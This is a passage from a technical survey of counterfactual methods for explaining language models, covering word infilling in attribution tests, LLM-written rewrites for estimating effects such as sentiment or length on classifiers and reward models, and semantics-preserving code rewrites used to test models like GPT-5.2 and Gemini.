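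The flaw casts doubt on one of the original results. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews to improve its guesses, and the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007. They considered this an improvement because "film" expresses no opinion. But the classifier hadn't changed. Fine-tuning on film reviews makes BERT better at predicting "film", so the word's score would have fallen even if the classifier relied on it.

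A low score for a predictable word is not always a mistake. Harbecke and Alt interpret the score as the value of the information the word adds to the rest of the sentence, and "stepping" adds little once "stone" is there. This is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show which words the classifier uses. The two inputs of the earlier function f = x₁ are always equal in the data, so infilling x₁ from x₂ restores the original value. The score of x₁ is then zero, even though f depends only on x₁.

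Two words can also be predictable from each other. BERT gives "stone" a probability of 0.9760 when "stepping" is present, so both words score near zero and the explanation leaves out the phrase that expresses the praise. Shapley values based on the same conditional probabilities would at least divide the credit between the two words, because they include cases where both are unknown.

One fix is to leave out the original word and average over the rest, which gives the full drop of 0.55 in the example. Pham and colleagues reject this because the remaining candidates are so unlikely that the sentences would again be off-distribution. For "stepping", the alternatives have a combined probability of about 2%, which is small but not negligible. The objection is harder to answer for another of their examples, "hot air balloons", where BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Letting BERT put "hot"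 back satisfies the support requirement, but then the edit hasn't removed the word it was meant to remove.

Replacing whole phrases is more promising. If both "stepping" and "stone" are missing, the gap could hold "start" or "showcase", so BERT is much less likely to restore the original. Kim and colleagues had already extended their formula to several words by multiplying the probability of one candidate by the probability of the next given the first. But the resulting score is for the whole phrase, so it can't show how much each word contributed.

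### Tests that remove words in the same way

Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalization outperformed two simpler methods. Their test replaces the words each method scores highest, one at a time, until 20% of the text has changed, and tracks the classifier's confidence. A small area under the confidence curve means confidence fell quickly, so the scores had ranked influential words first. But the test uses BERT to choose the replacements, as input marginalization does.

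Pham and colleagues ran the test both by replacing words with BERT's best guess and by deleting them. They also added deletion as a way of computing the scores. Lower values are better.

| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | **0.4241** |
| SST-2, test infills with BERT | **0.4922** | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
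| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | **0.2506** |
| e-SNLI, test infills with BERT | **0.2816** | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |

Input marginalization is the worst method whenever the test deletes words and the best whenever the test infills them. The same reversal occurred on SST-2 with RoBERTa instead of BERT.

Part of this follows from how the scores are calculated. Plain deletion gives its highest score to the word whose deletion lowers confidence most, so no other ranking can beat it at the first step of a deletion test. A test that infills with BERT has a different bias. When BERT's best guess is the original word, the text doesn't change and confidence can't fall, so the test penalizes any method that ranks predictable words highly, which input marginalization seldom does. Pham and colleagues point out that Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness share the problem, because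 they too favour scores computed with the same kind of removal that they use.

Their study used six metrics over the three datasets, but not all six on each. Two of the remaining four were versions of ROAR, which removes high-scoring words and retrains the classifier. Lower accuracy after retraining is better. They ran both versions on SST-2. With 10% of words deleted, accuracy was 76.22% for input marginalization and 74.59% for plain deletion (p = 0.037). The other five comparisons, which removed more words or used BERT infilling, showed no significant difference, and input marginalization was slightly ahead in two of them. Six independent comparisons of equally good methods would produce at least one p-value this low about a fifth of the time. The retraining results therefore give no reason to prefer input marginalization, but they don't show that it is worse.

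Pham and colleagues also compared the scores with words that people had highlighted as important. Plain deletion matched the highlighted words better than input marginalization did on all three datasets. The gap was widest on MultiRC, where deletion recovered 29% of the highlighted words and input marginalization 6%. Annotators had marked whole sentences there, which helps any method that selects many words. Agreement with people is also doubtful evidence of what a classifier relies on, since it may use words no person would choose. *ICE* found almost no correlation between such agreement and its own faithfulness test on three language models.

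The sixth metric was the test with random weights. Input marginalization showed no advantage on the four metrics other than the two deletion tests, but Pham and colleagues tested a shortened version that used only BERT's ten most likely words. On SST-2, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of the original method. The two versions had similar results on the deletion tests.

*ICE* switches between removal methods and also compares the selected words with 50 random selections of the same size. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the selected words beat random ones 86.4% of the time when the test deleted the other words, but 42.6% of the time when it replaced them with words from other texts. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%, which is much better evidence that the explanation had found influential words. Neither version of the test has full support, since words from other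 texts rarely form a sentence.

### Removing half the words at once

Pham and colleagues' second explanation for why input marginalization brought no benefit is that deleting one word does little damage. Deletion lowered their classifiers' accuracy by 3.5 points on SST, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC, while replacing the word with BERT's guesses lowered it by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points. But accuracy misses changes in confidence that leave the label the same. The padding token in "clearly, great fun" lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.089 without changing its answer, and that was enough to make a comma look important.

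The damage is much greater in LIME, a popular attribution method from 2016. LIME makes many copies of a text (1,000 in these experiments) and randomly deletes about half the words from each. It runs the classifier on all the copies, then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present. Each word's coefficient is its score. The deletions lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points on the three datasets, so the formula describes a classifier that is often responding to fragments.

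Pham and colleagues modified LIME to replace each removed word with BERT's best guess. On SST-2, they compared this version with ordinary LIME at three shares of removed words and with three ways of removing them. Accuracy after retraining was lower, and therefore better, for the modified version in all nine comparisons. When the top 20% of words were deleted, accuracy was 72.2% with the modified version and 75.3% with ordinary LIME. This result is more convincing than the earlier success of input marginalization because infilling also did better when the test itself used plain deletion. The largest gap, 6.6 points at 30% removal, is harder to interpret because accuracy for ordinary LIME rose from 75.3% to 77.5% as more words were removed.

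Infilling may work better in LIME because LIME removes many words at once. BERT can easily restore "stepping" when "stone" is present, but about half the copies that lack "stepping" also lack "stone". BERT therefore restores the original word less often, and the word's predictability lowers its score less. It still lowers the score somewhat, because LIME records a word as absent even when BERT has put it back.

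Infilling did not improve agreement with human highlights. The overlap score was 0.319 for ordinary LIME and 0.317 with infilling, and fine-tuning BERT on film reviews didn't help.

### Infilling with newer language models

The finding that deleting a word does little harm came from classifiers fine-tuned for one task. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small 2024 language model, with a version trained to follow instructions in general. They altered 10% to 50% of the words in film reviews and counted a text as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews.

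For the instruction-following version, deletion put between 20% and 81% of texts over this limit, depending on the attribution method used to choose the words. A mask token put at least 93% over it, and infilling by a second language model put between 1% and 11% over it. For the fine-tuned version, no method put more than 2.3% of texts over the limit. The altered texts may still have been unfamiliar to it, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to detect unusual text, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note. Conclusions about deletion drawn from fine-tuned classifiers therefore don't carry over to a model that is only prompted.

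Researchers have since used infilling to explain generated text as well as labels. *ReAGent* (2024) replaces tokens with RoBERTa's predictions and measures how the probability of the next token changes. *CELL your Model* (2024) infills parts of a prompt to find small changes that lead to a different kind of response. Some newer models may not need a second model for this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. [MASK] is therefore an ordinary input for it.

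Two recent versions of LIME use large language models to write the altered texts. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) generates paraphrases. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that a paraphrase can change syntax, tone and vocabulary together, so the effect can't be attributed to any one word. Their method, *LIME-LLM*, fixes which words must stay and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill only the gaps. It needs 20 altered texts for each explanation.

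The methods were tested on BERT classifiers with 150 texts in which people had marked the words that were the reasons for each label. The measure is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random scores would give about 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by deleting words | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
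| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | **0.681** | **0.627** | **0.598** |

Deleting words can't fully explain LIME's low scores, which Mihaila and colleagues attribute to broken text, because SHAP also deletes words and does far better than LIME on toxic posts and ungrammatical sentences. LIME-LLM scores between 0.05 and 0.15 higher than SHAP.

For half the altered texts, LIME-LLM instructs Claude to push the text towards a different label, not just fill gaps with likely words, and it preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. The words Claude treats as expressing sentiment therefore affect the experiment, and they are probably similar to the ones annotators would choose. A test based on human highlights will give a better score for that similarity whether or not the classifier uses those words. Input marginalization had the same kind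 of advantage when BERT chose the replacements in its test. This advantage may explain why LIME-LLM improved agreement with people when BERT infilling had not. Mihaila and colleagues did not run a retraining test, which would have been less affected by this bias.

The choice of language model also affects the result. When GPT-4.1 replaced Claude, the score on film reviews fell from 0.681 to 0.578, but with Gemini 3 Flash it was 0.682. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the toxic posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. The classifiers were the same in every case, so an auditor who uses infilling should repeat the analysis with a second language model before attributing a word's score to the classifier.

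## Rewriting a whole text to change one property

Sentiment, length and complexity are spread over a whole text, so a researcher studying their effect on a model has to change more than one word. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) judged that generating a text that differs from another in only one concept was intractable in most cases, so they trained a language model to leave the concept out of its internal representation instead. Today a researcher can use a language model to rewrite the text, which will usually change the intended property but often a few others too.

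### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

A short review reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Had the service been good and everything else the same, the customer might have written "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." A model that predicts star ratings can score both versions, and the difference is the effect of service on its output for this review:

effect = f(review with good service) − f(review with bad service).

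The example comes from *CEBaB*, in which Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected such pairs on a large scale. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and had crowd workers make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned while leaving the rest alone. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it a star rating. The table shows the average effect, in stars, of turning an aspect from negative to positive.

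| Aspect | Readers' ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but BERT responds to service by almost half a star more than readers do.

On the target test, 99% of the edits received the intended label. The evidence for isolation is weaker because the labels show whether the other three aspects stayed the same but don't cover tone, spelling or length, and many edits changed a large part of the text.

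Human edits are expensive, so Abraham and colleagues also used the pairs to grade methods that estimate the effects without such edits. The best method overall was a simple baseline that finds another customer's review with the aspects the edited review should have, then compares the model's outputs on that review and the original. This form of matching needs no rewriting, but the two customers' reviews may differ in much besides the service.

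### What the prompt should hold fixed

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to edit the reviews. They compared the effects computed from its rewrites with those computed from the human edits, on five sentiment models. The average error was 0.30 when the prompt included a few examples, against 0.52 for the best of their matching methods, 0.58 for the CEBaB baseline and 0.66 for a randomly chosen review.

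The prompt has to state what else may change, and that depends on how the properties cause one another. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who messages an online doctor about a severe cough, a sore throat and a dulled sense of taste. A classifier suggests a diagnosis from the message. To learn how much the cough affects the diagnosis, a researcher asks for a version of the message with a milder cough.

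In their example, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste. The loss of taste is a confounder because it occurs with the cough but isn't caused by it. When asked to remove the cough from a text, a language model trained on many patients' accounts might remove both symptoms, and the researcher would then attribute the effect of both to the cough. The prompt must therefore include an instruction to keep the loss of taste.

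The sore throat is different because heavy coughing can cause it, which makes it a mediator, a step on the path from the cough to the text. Suppose that weakening the cough alone lowers the classifier's probability of flu by 0.30, and also removing the sore throat lowers it by another 0.20. If a milder cough would prevent the sore throat in half of such patients, the total effect of the cough is 0.30 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.40. A prompt that holds the sore throat fixed recovers only the direct effect of 0.30, so a prompt meant to measure the total effect must allow the sore throat to change.

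If changing one symptom is allowed to change others, the language model has to judge how they are medically related. When Gat and colleagues told GPT-4 that a cough could affect the throat, one rewrite left the throat painful and another reduced the pain to a slight soreness. The estimate then depends on how often GPT-4 eases the throat, which may differ from how often a milder cough would. They suggest reweighting the rewrites by the true probability, but that probability has to be known. A researcher who only wants to know what the classifier responds to can avoid the problem by estimating the direct effect.

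### Rewriting twice

Developers train a language model using the scores a reward model gives its answers. If the reward model gives answers higher scores just for being longer, training will produce long-winded answers. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers does not isolate the effect of length, because the long ones may also be better informed. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses GPT-4o to rewrite each answer to change only one attribute.

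GPT-4o also corrected typos and smoothed the phrasing, whatever the instruction. Suppose a positive review scores 5.0 and a version that differed only in sentiment would score 4.0, so the effect of positive sentiment is 1.0. If these extra edits add 0.8, the negative rewrite scores 4.8, and comparing it with the original suggests an effect of only 0.2.

RATE has the language model rewrite the negative version to be positive again. The new text has the original sentiment and the tidier prose, so it scores 5.8. Both rewrites have the tidier prose, and their scores differ by 5.8 − 4.8 = 1.0.

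Write R for the reward and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of text y, where w is 1 if the rewrite should have the attribute and 0 if it should not. For a text that starts with the attribute, the estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and for a text that starts without it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

RATE averages these differences over many texts. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased if the off-target features of a rewritten text follow the same distribution in whichever direction the attribute is changed, and if those features add to the reward separately from the attribute. They present these as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer.

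Small changes to the example break one assumption or the other. The true effect for the original review is 1.0 in every row.

| What rewriting does | Negative rewrite | Positive rewrite of it | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying adds 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Positive rewrites also gain a cheerful opening worth 0.5 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| The second pass polishes further and adds another 0.8 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
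| Tidying adds 0.8 to positive texts but 0.2 to negative ones | 4.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

In the last row, rewriting once gives a closer estimate than rewriting twice. The scores of tidied reviews do differ by 1.6, but the researcher asked about reviews as customers wrote them.

Estimates from single rewrites can also be right on average. For example, if an equally untidy negative review scores 4.0 and its positive rewrite scores 5.8, this suggests an effect of 1.8, and the mean of 0.2 and 1.8 is 1.0. The errors cancel if positive and negative reviews are equally common and equally untidy, but not if the untidiness is concentrated in one kind.

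Reber and colleagues deliberately added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. They then measured how beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's score, an effect that should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and still −5.6 when rewritten again to begin with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. As they added more typos across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became steadily more negative, while the estimate from RATE, which compares the two rewrites, stayed near zero.

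In another test, they measured how length affects a sentiment classifier, an effect that should again be close to zero. As they raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%, the plain comparison of averages changed a great deal, the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate hardly changed. A third test, on 5,148 answers with human ratings for helpfulness, had similar results, except that the single-rewrite estimate was nearly as stable as RATE's.

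These tests are good at catching errors that depend on the mix of texts, but less good at catching those that depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o gave every positive rewrite a cheerful opening, RATE would be wrong by the same amount in every mix, so its estimates would look just as stable. The typo test can't detect this problem either, because GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions.

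On real reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the plain comparison did, and larger effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They print eight randomly chosen answers from a question-answering dataset, with their scores before and after rewriting for length. The average effect of length across the eight is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. One answer, typed mostly in lower case, gained 0.038 when GPT-4o lengthened it and lost only 0.007 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain came from something other than length. Eight answers are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but all eight single-rewrite differences were positive, compared with five of the eight double-rewrite differences.

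### Several versions of one change

The same tables contain a case where the second rewrite goes wrong. An answer recommending bouillabaisse as a "great example" of a seafood soup was labeled negative in sentiment and scored 0.100. GPT-4o's positive version called the soup wonderful and scored 0.102. When asked to reverse the sentiment of that version, GPT-4o called the soup disappointing, and the score fell to 0.051. The original was mildly approving despite its label, so the second rewrite was much more negative than the original. As a result, the single rewrite gives an effect of 0.002 for going from mild approval to praise, while the double rewrite gives 0.052 for going from complaint to praise.

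Reber and colleagues noticed that sentiment is ill-defined for neutral questions. Two rewrites turned a question about folding clothes to the same size into one about folding them to "annoyingly the same size". They inspected samples by eye for such cases, and their main comparison of reward models uses other datasets.

Better labels solve only part of the problem, because most attributes can change in several ways. CEBaB's workers could make a review more favorable about the food by deleting a complaint or by replacing it with praise. Deleting the complaint raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.00 star, and replacing it with praise raised the rating by 1.90 stars. CEBaB records these as separate changes, but an instruction to make an answer "more helpful" doesn't specify which change the language model should make. Suppose that adding relevant facts raises the reward by 1.0 and adding a friendly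 closing line raises it by 0.1. A language model that adds facts to 20% of answers and closing lines to the rest will produce an average effect of 0.28, while one that adds facts to 80% will produce 0.82. Both figures are unbiased, but helpfulness has no single effect, since the average depends on which edits the language model makes.

More specific instructions help. Reber and colleagues suggest asking for "additional relevant information or clarification", though they accept that this changes the attribute they measure. Averaging the effects of several rewrites also helps, but only with random variation. When Gat and colleagues used ten rewrites per review instead of one, the average error fell from 0.30 to 0.28. If the language model tends to add closing lines, most of the ten rewrites will still contain them.

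Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, include the ambiguity in their definition of the effect. They treat the rewriting prompt as a function g that turns each text W into g(W), and estimate the average difference in outcome between W and g(W). This difference has a definite value, but it is the effect of using that prompt with that language model. Calling it the effect of anger still requires an argument that g changes only anger. They also require the rewritten texts to stay within the range of the observed ones, because readers have reacted only to the observed texts and a model has to predict their reactions to the rewrites. The same requirement applies to a study of a reward model if its result is meant to describe ordinary answers.

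### Texts from a known causal model

Grading these methods requires a correct answer to compare them with. In CEBaB, a person writes how they think the review would have read, but another person might write it differently. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead generates its texts from equations that define the counterfactual exactly.

One of their datasets consists of interviews between nurses and a personnel officer, from which a model predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. Toker and colleagues draw the nurse's gender, race and age at random. Each of the other characteristics depends on some of these and on a random noise term. The equation for the department is

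department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise,

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, and each racial group has a number, with 0 for African American. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry.

An African American man with a noise value of 0.9 has a sum of 1.8, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. To find the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues keep the noise at 0.9 and set gender to 0. The sum is now 1.3, which rounds to 1, so the same nurse, as a woman, works in intensive care. Drawing new noise would have produced a different nurse. One of the pairs they print shows this change, from a man in psychiatry to a woman in intensive care.

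GPT-4o then writes the interview from the list of characteristics, an outline and a few facts about the nurse's life. The outline and facts stay the same in both versions. GPT-4o always chooses the most likely next token, because random sampling could produce an entirely new story. (Resampling a model's own reasoning, a later case, instead averages over the randomness.) The other datasets contain patients' descriptions of symptoms and job applicants' personal statements.

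Toker and colleagues tested seven methods of estimating the effect for an individual text, on up to five models. A perfect method has an error of zero. The ordering score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes raises a label's probability more. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Error | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on the embeddings of a model fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
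| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on the embeddings of an untuned model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's activations (symptom data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Part of the best method's lead comes from the choice of models. The method matches texts using a fine-tuned copy of the language model DeBERTa, and its error was 0.16 when the model being explained was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. When the model was GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for matching on concept probabilities.

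On LIBERTy, language-model rewrites did worse than every form of matching, though they had easily beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models both edit a text as little as possible, so the rewrites resembled CEBaB's human edits. In LIBERTy, changing a nurse's gender may also change her department, licence and seniority. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote the rewrites, had no access to the equations or the noise, so it couldn't have predicted that this particular nurse would move to intensive care.

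On this account, the rewrites failed mainly because a minimal edit approximates the direct effect, while LIBERTy's reference is the total effect. A comparison of prompts on the job applications complicates this explanation. Toker and colleagues say the best prompt is the one that fixes confounders and lets mediators vary, but its error was 0.57, compared with 0.54 for a prompt that fixed everything else. Letting the mediators vary should have brought the rewrites closer to the reference, but Gemini's guesses about the mediators may have been worse than leaving them unchanged.

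Some of the error may also come from differences in style between GPT-4o, which wrote the original texts, and Gemini, which wrote the rewrites. Matching avoids this problem because it compares two texts by GPT-4o. Rewriting the texts a second time, as RATE does, would show how much the difference in style matters.

### What synthetic texts leave out

LIBERTy's counterfactuals are exact in that the equations and GPT-4o determine them completely, but they may differ in more than the chosen property. In the printed pair, the man is called James and says he has been doing well in a busy time, while the woman has no name and opens by describing the intensive care unit. The equations required the change of department, but the name is missing only because GPT-4o was responding to a slightly different prompt. A model's reaction to the name still counts towards the effect of gender.

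The rewritten text can also fail to show the intended change. Annotators found 97.9% of the assigned characteristics in the interviews and all of them in the symptom descriptions, but only 84.7% in the job applications. If an application doesn't reveal the applicant's race, changing race in the equations gives the model little to react to, and the low score doesn't measure how the model treats applicants whose race is apparent.

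The interviews have the opposite defect, since the personnel officer asks the nurse's gender and the nurse answers that he is male. People usually reveal such things through names, pronouns and passing remarks. A model may respond differently to those cues, especially if its developers trained it to disregard explicit statements of race or gender.

Toker and colleagues suspect that such training explains the low sensitivity of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to demographic details. Their figures only partly support this. Changing an applicant's age shifted GPT-4o's output by 0.355, while in the equations it shifted the quality label by 0.913. But changing a nurse's race shifted GPT-4o's output by 0.724, more than the 0.484 in the equations and the most of any of the five models. In the interviews, Llama's output changed little with race, gender or age, and not much more with symptoms. Neither model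 had been trained on these data, so there was little reason to expect either to reproduce the equations' effects.

Toker and colleagues argue that texts don't need to be realistic to compare explanation methods, because an explanation should describe the model whether the model learned from real or invented patterns. This is right for the texts they tested, but it doesn't establish that the same methods would perform best on texts written by people, and the reversal between CEBaB and LIBERTy is a reason to doubt it. Toker and colleagues also point out that language models write a growing share of the text that other models read, so synthetic text is the normal input for some uses.

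### Steering a model while it writes

A researcher can also change a property by intervening inside the language model that writes the text. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits an activation into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. While the model writes a comment, they strengthen one feature by an amount α between 0 and 1.2 times the size of the activation. They produced 607,500 texts using 25 settings of α for each of 300 source texts per dataset, and several dozen features. Social scientists could show such texts to readers and ask, for example, how civil the texts seem.

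Strengthening a feature also changes other things about the text. The standard remedy is to control for them statistically with an embedding, a vector that summarises the whole text. But the embedding also encodes how strongly the feature is present, so the overlap condition fails, as it did for the polite and rude emails.

Feldman and colleagues first remove from the embedding what the treatment can predict. They call a text treated if the feature's measured strength is in the top fifth and untreated if it is in the bottom fifth, and drop the rest. They train a model to predict each number xⱼ in the embedding from the treatment, and keep only the remainder, xⱼ − x̂ⱼ. They control for these remainders, which predict the treatment less well than the full embedding does. They prove that the resulting bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the off-target properties of treated and untreated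 texts still differ once the controls are equal, and L is the most that the average outcome can change per unit of that difference. With L = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the bias is at most 0.2.

The procedure restores overlap, but it may also discard the information needed to correct for off-target changes. Suppose strengthening an "anger" feature nearly always adds exclamation marks. Because the treatment predicts the exclamation marks, the procedure subtracts them from the embedding along with the anger. The controls no longer account for the added exclamation marks, so any effect of those marks on readers counts as an effect of anger. The bound allows for this because δ stays large, but δ refers to properties that nobody has measured.

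In simulations with a true average effect of 5, the method had much less bias than controlling for the full embedding. However, Feldman and colleagues computed the simulated outcomes from the treatment and the same remainders that the method controls for, so an off-target change, such as exclamation marks that always accompany anger, could not affect those outcomes separately. The simulations are good evidence that the method deals with the lack of overlap, but they don't show how well it handles off-target changes in texts that people read.

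## Rewriting programs without changing what they do

Researchers can run a program before and after an edit to check whether its behaviour changed, but they can't run a review to check whether an edit changed anything besides its sentiment. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines two code bases as equivalent if they behave alike on every possible input: they return the same value or raise the same error, have the same side effects, and either both halt or both run forever. A semantics-preserving transformation is a rewrite that always produces an equivalent program. If a model's answer changes after such a rewrite, a change in the program's behaviour can't be the reason.

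### Four rewrites of one function

This Python function joins all the words that are shorter than a limit:

```python
def join_short(words, limit):
    result = ""
    for word in words:
        if len(word) < limit:
            result = result + word
    return result
```

Given the words "to", "day" and "tomorrow" and a limit of 4, it returns "today". It still does so after each of these rewrites.

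| Rewrite | New code |
|---|---|
| Renaming | `result` becomes `var0` everywhere |
| Operand swap | `len(word) < limit` becomes `limit > len(word)` |
| For-to-while | `i = 0` comes first, then `while i < len(words):`, with `word = words[i]` at the start of the loop and `i = i + 1` at the end |
| Dead-code insertion | `if False: result = "x"` appears before the last line |

All four are easy to get wrong. Swapping the operands of `+` turns "today" into "dayto", because order matters when Python joins text. The `while` version works on a list but crashes on a set, whose members have no numbered positions. Renaming `result` to `len` hides the built-in function that measures the words, so the program crashes. Mahmud and colleagues point out that even code that never runs can change the behaviour of a program that inspects its own structure. In a large project, the code that makes a rewrite unsafe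 may be far from the code being rewritten. For example, one rewrite used by Mahmud and colleagues inserts a call to Python's built-in `next`, which goes wrong in any module that defines its own `next`.

### How often the guarantee fails

In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found 94 supposedly safe transformations in 28 publications. They implemented 39 of them using code shared by four of the publications, applied them to C and C++ functions from open-source projects, and read up to 20 results for each. Of the 39, 23 changed what a function did. One moved the declaration of a loop variable into the first of two loops, although the second loop also used the variable.

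This doesn't mean that 23 earlier experiments were wrong. The original researchers used other programs, and some failures came from features those programs may have lacked, such as embedded assembly code. A transformation also failed if it produced even one bad result. But the 16 that passed may not be safe, because a transformation that breaks one function in 20 has a 36% chance of producing 20 good results in a row.

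Published examples can contain such mistakes too. *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) illustrates one of its eight transformations by wrapping the Java line `int r = f(s);` in a block that catches and ignores every error. If `f` fails, the original program stops, but the rewritten one continues.

Mahmud and colleagues tested their 14 transformations by applying each one wherever it fitted in three Python projects and running about 43,000 tests. No test's outcome changed. They don't regard this as proof, since tests cover only some inputs. A study may not need full equivalence. If a model has to predict a program's output on one input, the rewritten program only has to give the same output on that input.

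### GPT-5.2 and the renamed programs

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, set that task with short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark. In one test, they replaced all the names in each function with names from 50 popular Python projects, favouring the most common names. In another, they swapped operands, swapped blocks of code, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, and inserted dead code. They ran every rewritten program on its original input to confirm that the output was the same. This was a sensible precaution because the transformations in the second test came from earlier work called NatGen, and none of the 16 transformations that passed Hort and colleagues' check came from NatGen.

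Spiess and colleagues also changed the inputs, and they changed the prompt's instructions to ask the model to track types and report errors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.24 | 99.24 | 97.20 |
| Structure of the program | 76.40 | 95.79 | 87.92 |
| Names in the program | 75.75 | 98.37 | 93.88 |
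| Inputs only | 79.61 | 99.36 | 96.61 |
| Instructions only | 76.17 | 99.42 | 97.08 |

(The last two rows cover only the 684 programs with enough usable inputs. On these, GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% when nothing changed.)

Any departure from the published question seems to lower GPT-5.2's score by at least 19 points. It lost 19.5 points when only the inputs changed and every name stayed the same, and 23 points when the program and input were both untouched. Compared with its scores after those two changes, renaming lowered its score by only zero to four points, so the first and third rows alone don't show that GPT-5.2 relies heavily on names.

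One possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 had seen the benchmark, since CRUXEval came out in 2024 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page gives August 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff. But memory can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 got all ten changed inputs right for 56% of programs. It answered about 80% of the changed inputs correctly overall, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all ten right for only about 10% of programs. For the 56%, it could evidently work out answers to questions not in the benchmark.

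The difference from Gemini may also be partly due to the models' default settings, which Spiess and colleagues used. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 by default generates no reasoning before it answers, and the wording of the prompt is important at that setting. The benchmark's prompt asks only for the answer.

A better test of the role of names would rename the programs under the altered instructions, or use functions written after August 2025. Either would remove the advantage of the familiar question from both sides of the comparison. Spiess and colleagues deliberately tested each change separately and left combinations for later work.

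Gemini's results are easier to interpret because its accuracy hardly changed when the inputs or instructions did. Renaming lowered its accuracy by less than a point, which was not statistically significant, while restructuring caused a statistically significant drop of 3.5 points. That drop doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini depends on a familiar form, because dead code and a hand-written counter give a model more to keep track of and can make a program harder even if its output stays the same. OpenAI and Google have since released successors to both models.

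### Choosing the new names

A rewrite that preserves a program's meaning can still move it off-distribution. Spiess and colleagues used replacement names that are each common, but `request` is an unusual name for a loop counter. Other kinds of replacement have drawbacks too.

| New name | Example for `result` | Information in the old name | Where a model might meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | `var0` | Removed | Decompiled or minified code |
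| Random string | `qzvtk` | Removed | Deliberately obfuscated code |
| Common but irrelevant | `request` | Removed, with an accidental suggestion added | Everywhere, but seldom in this role |
| Misleading | `longest_word` | Replaced with false information | Badly maintained code |
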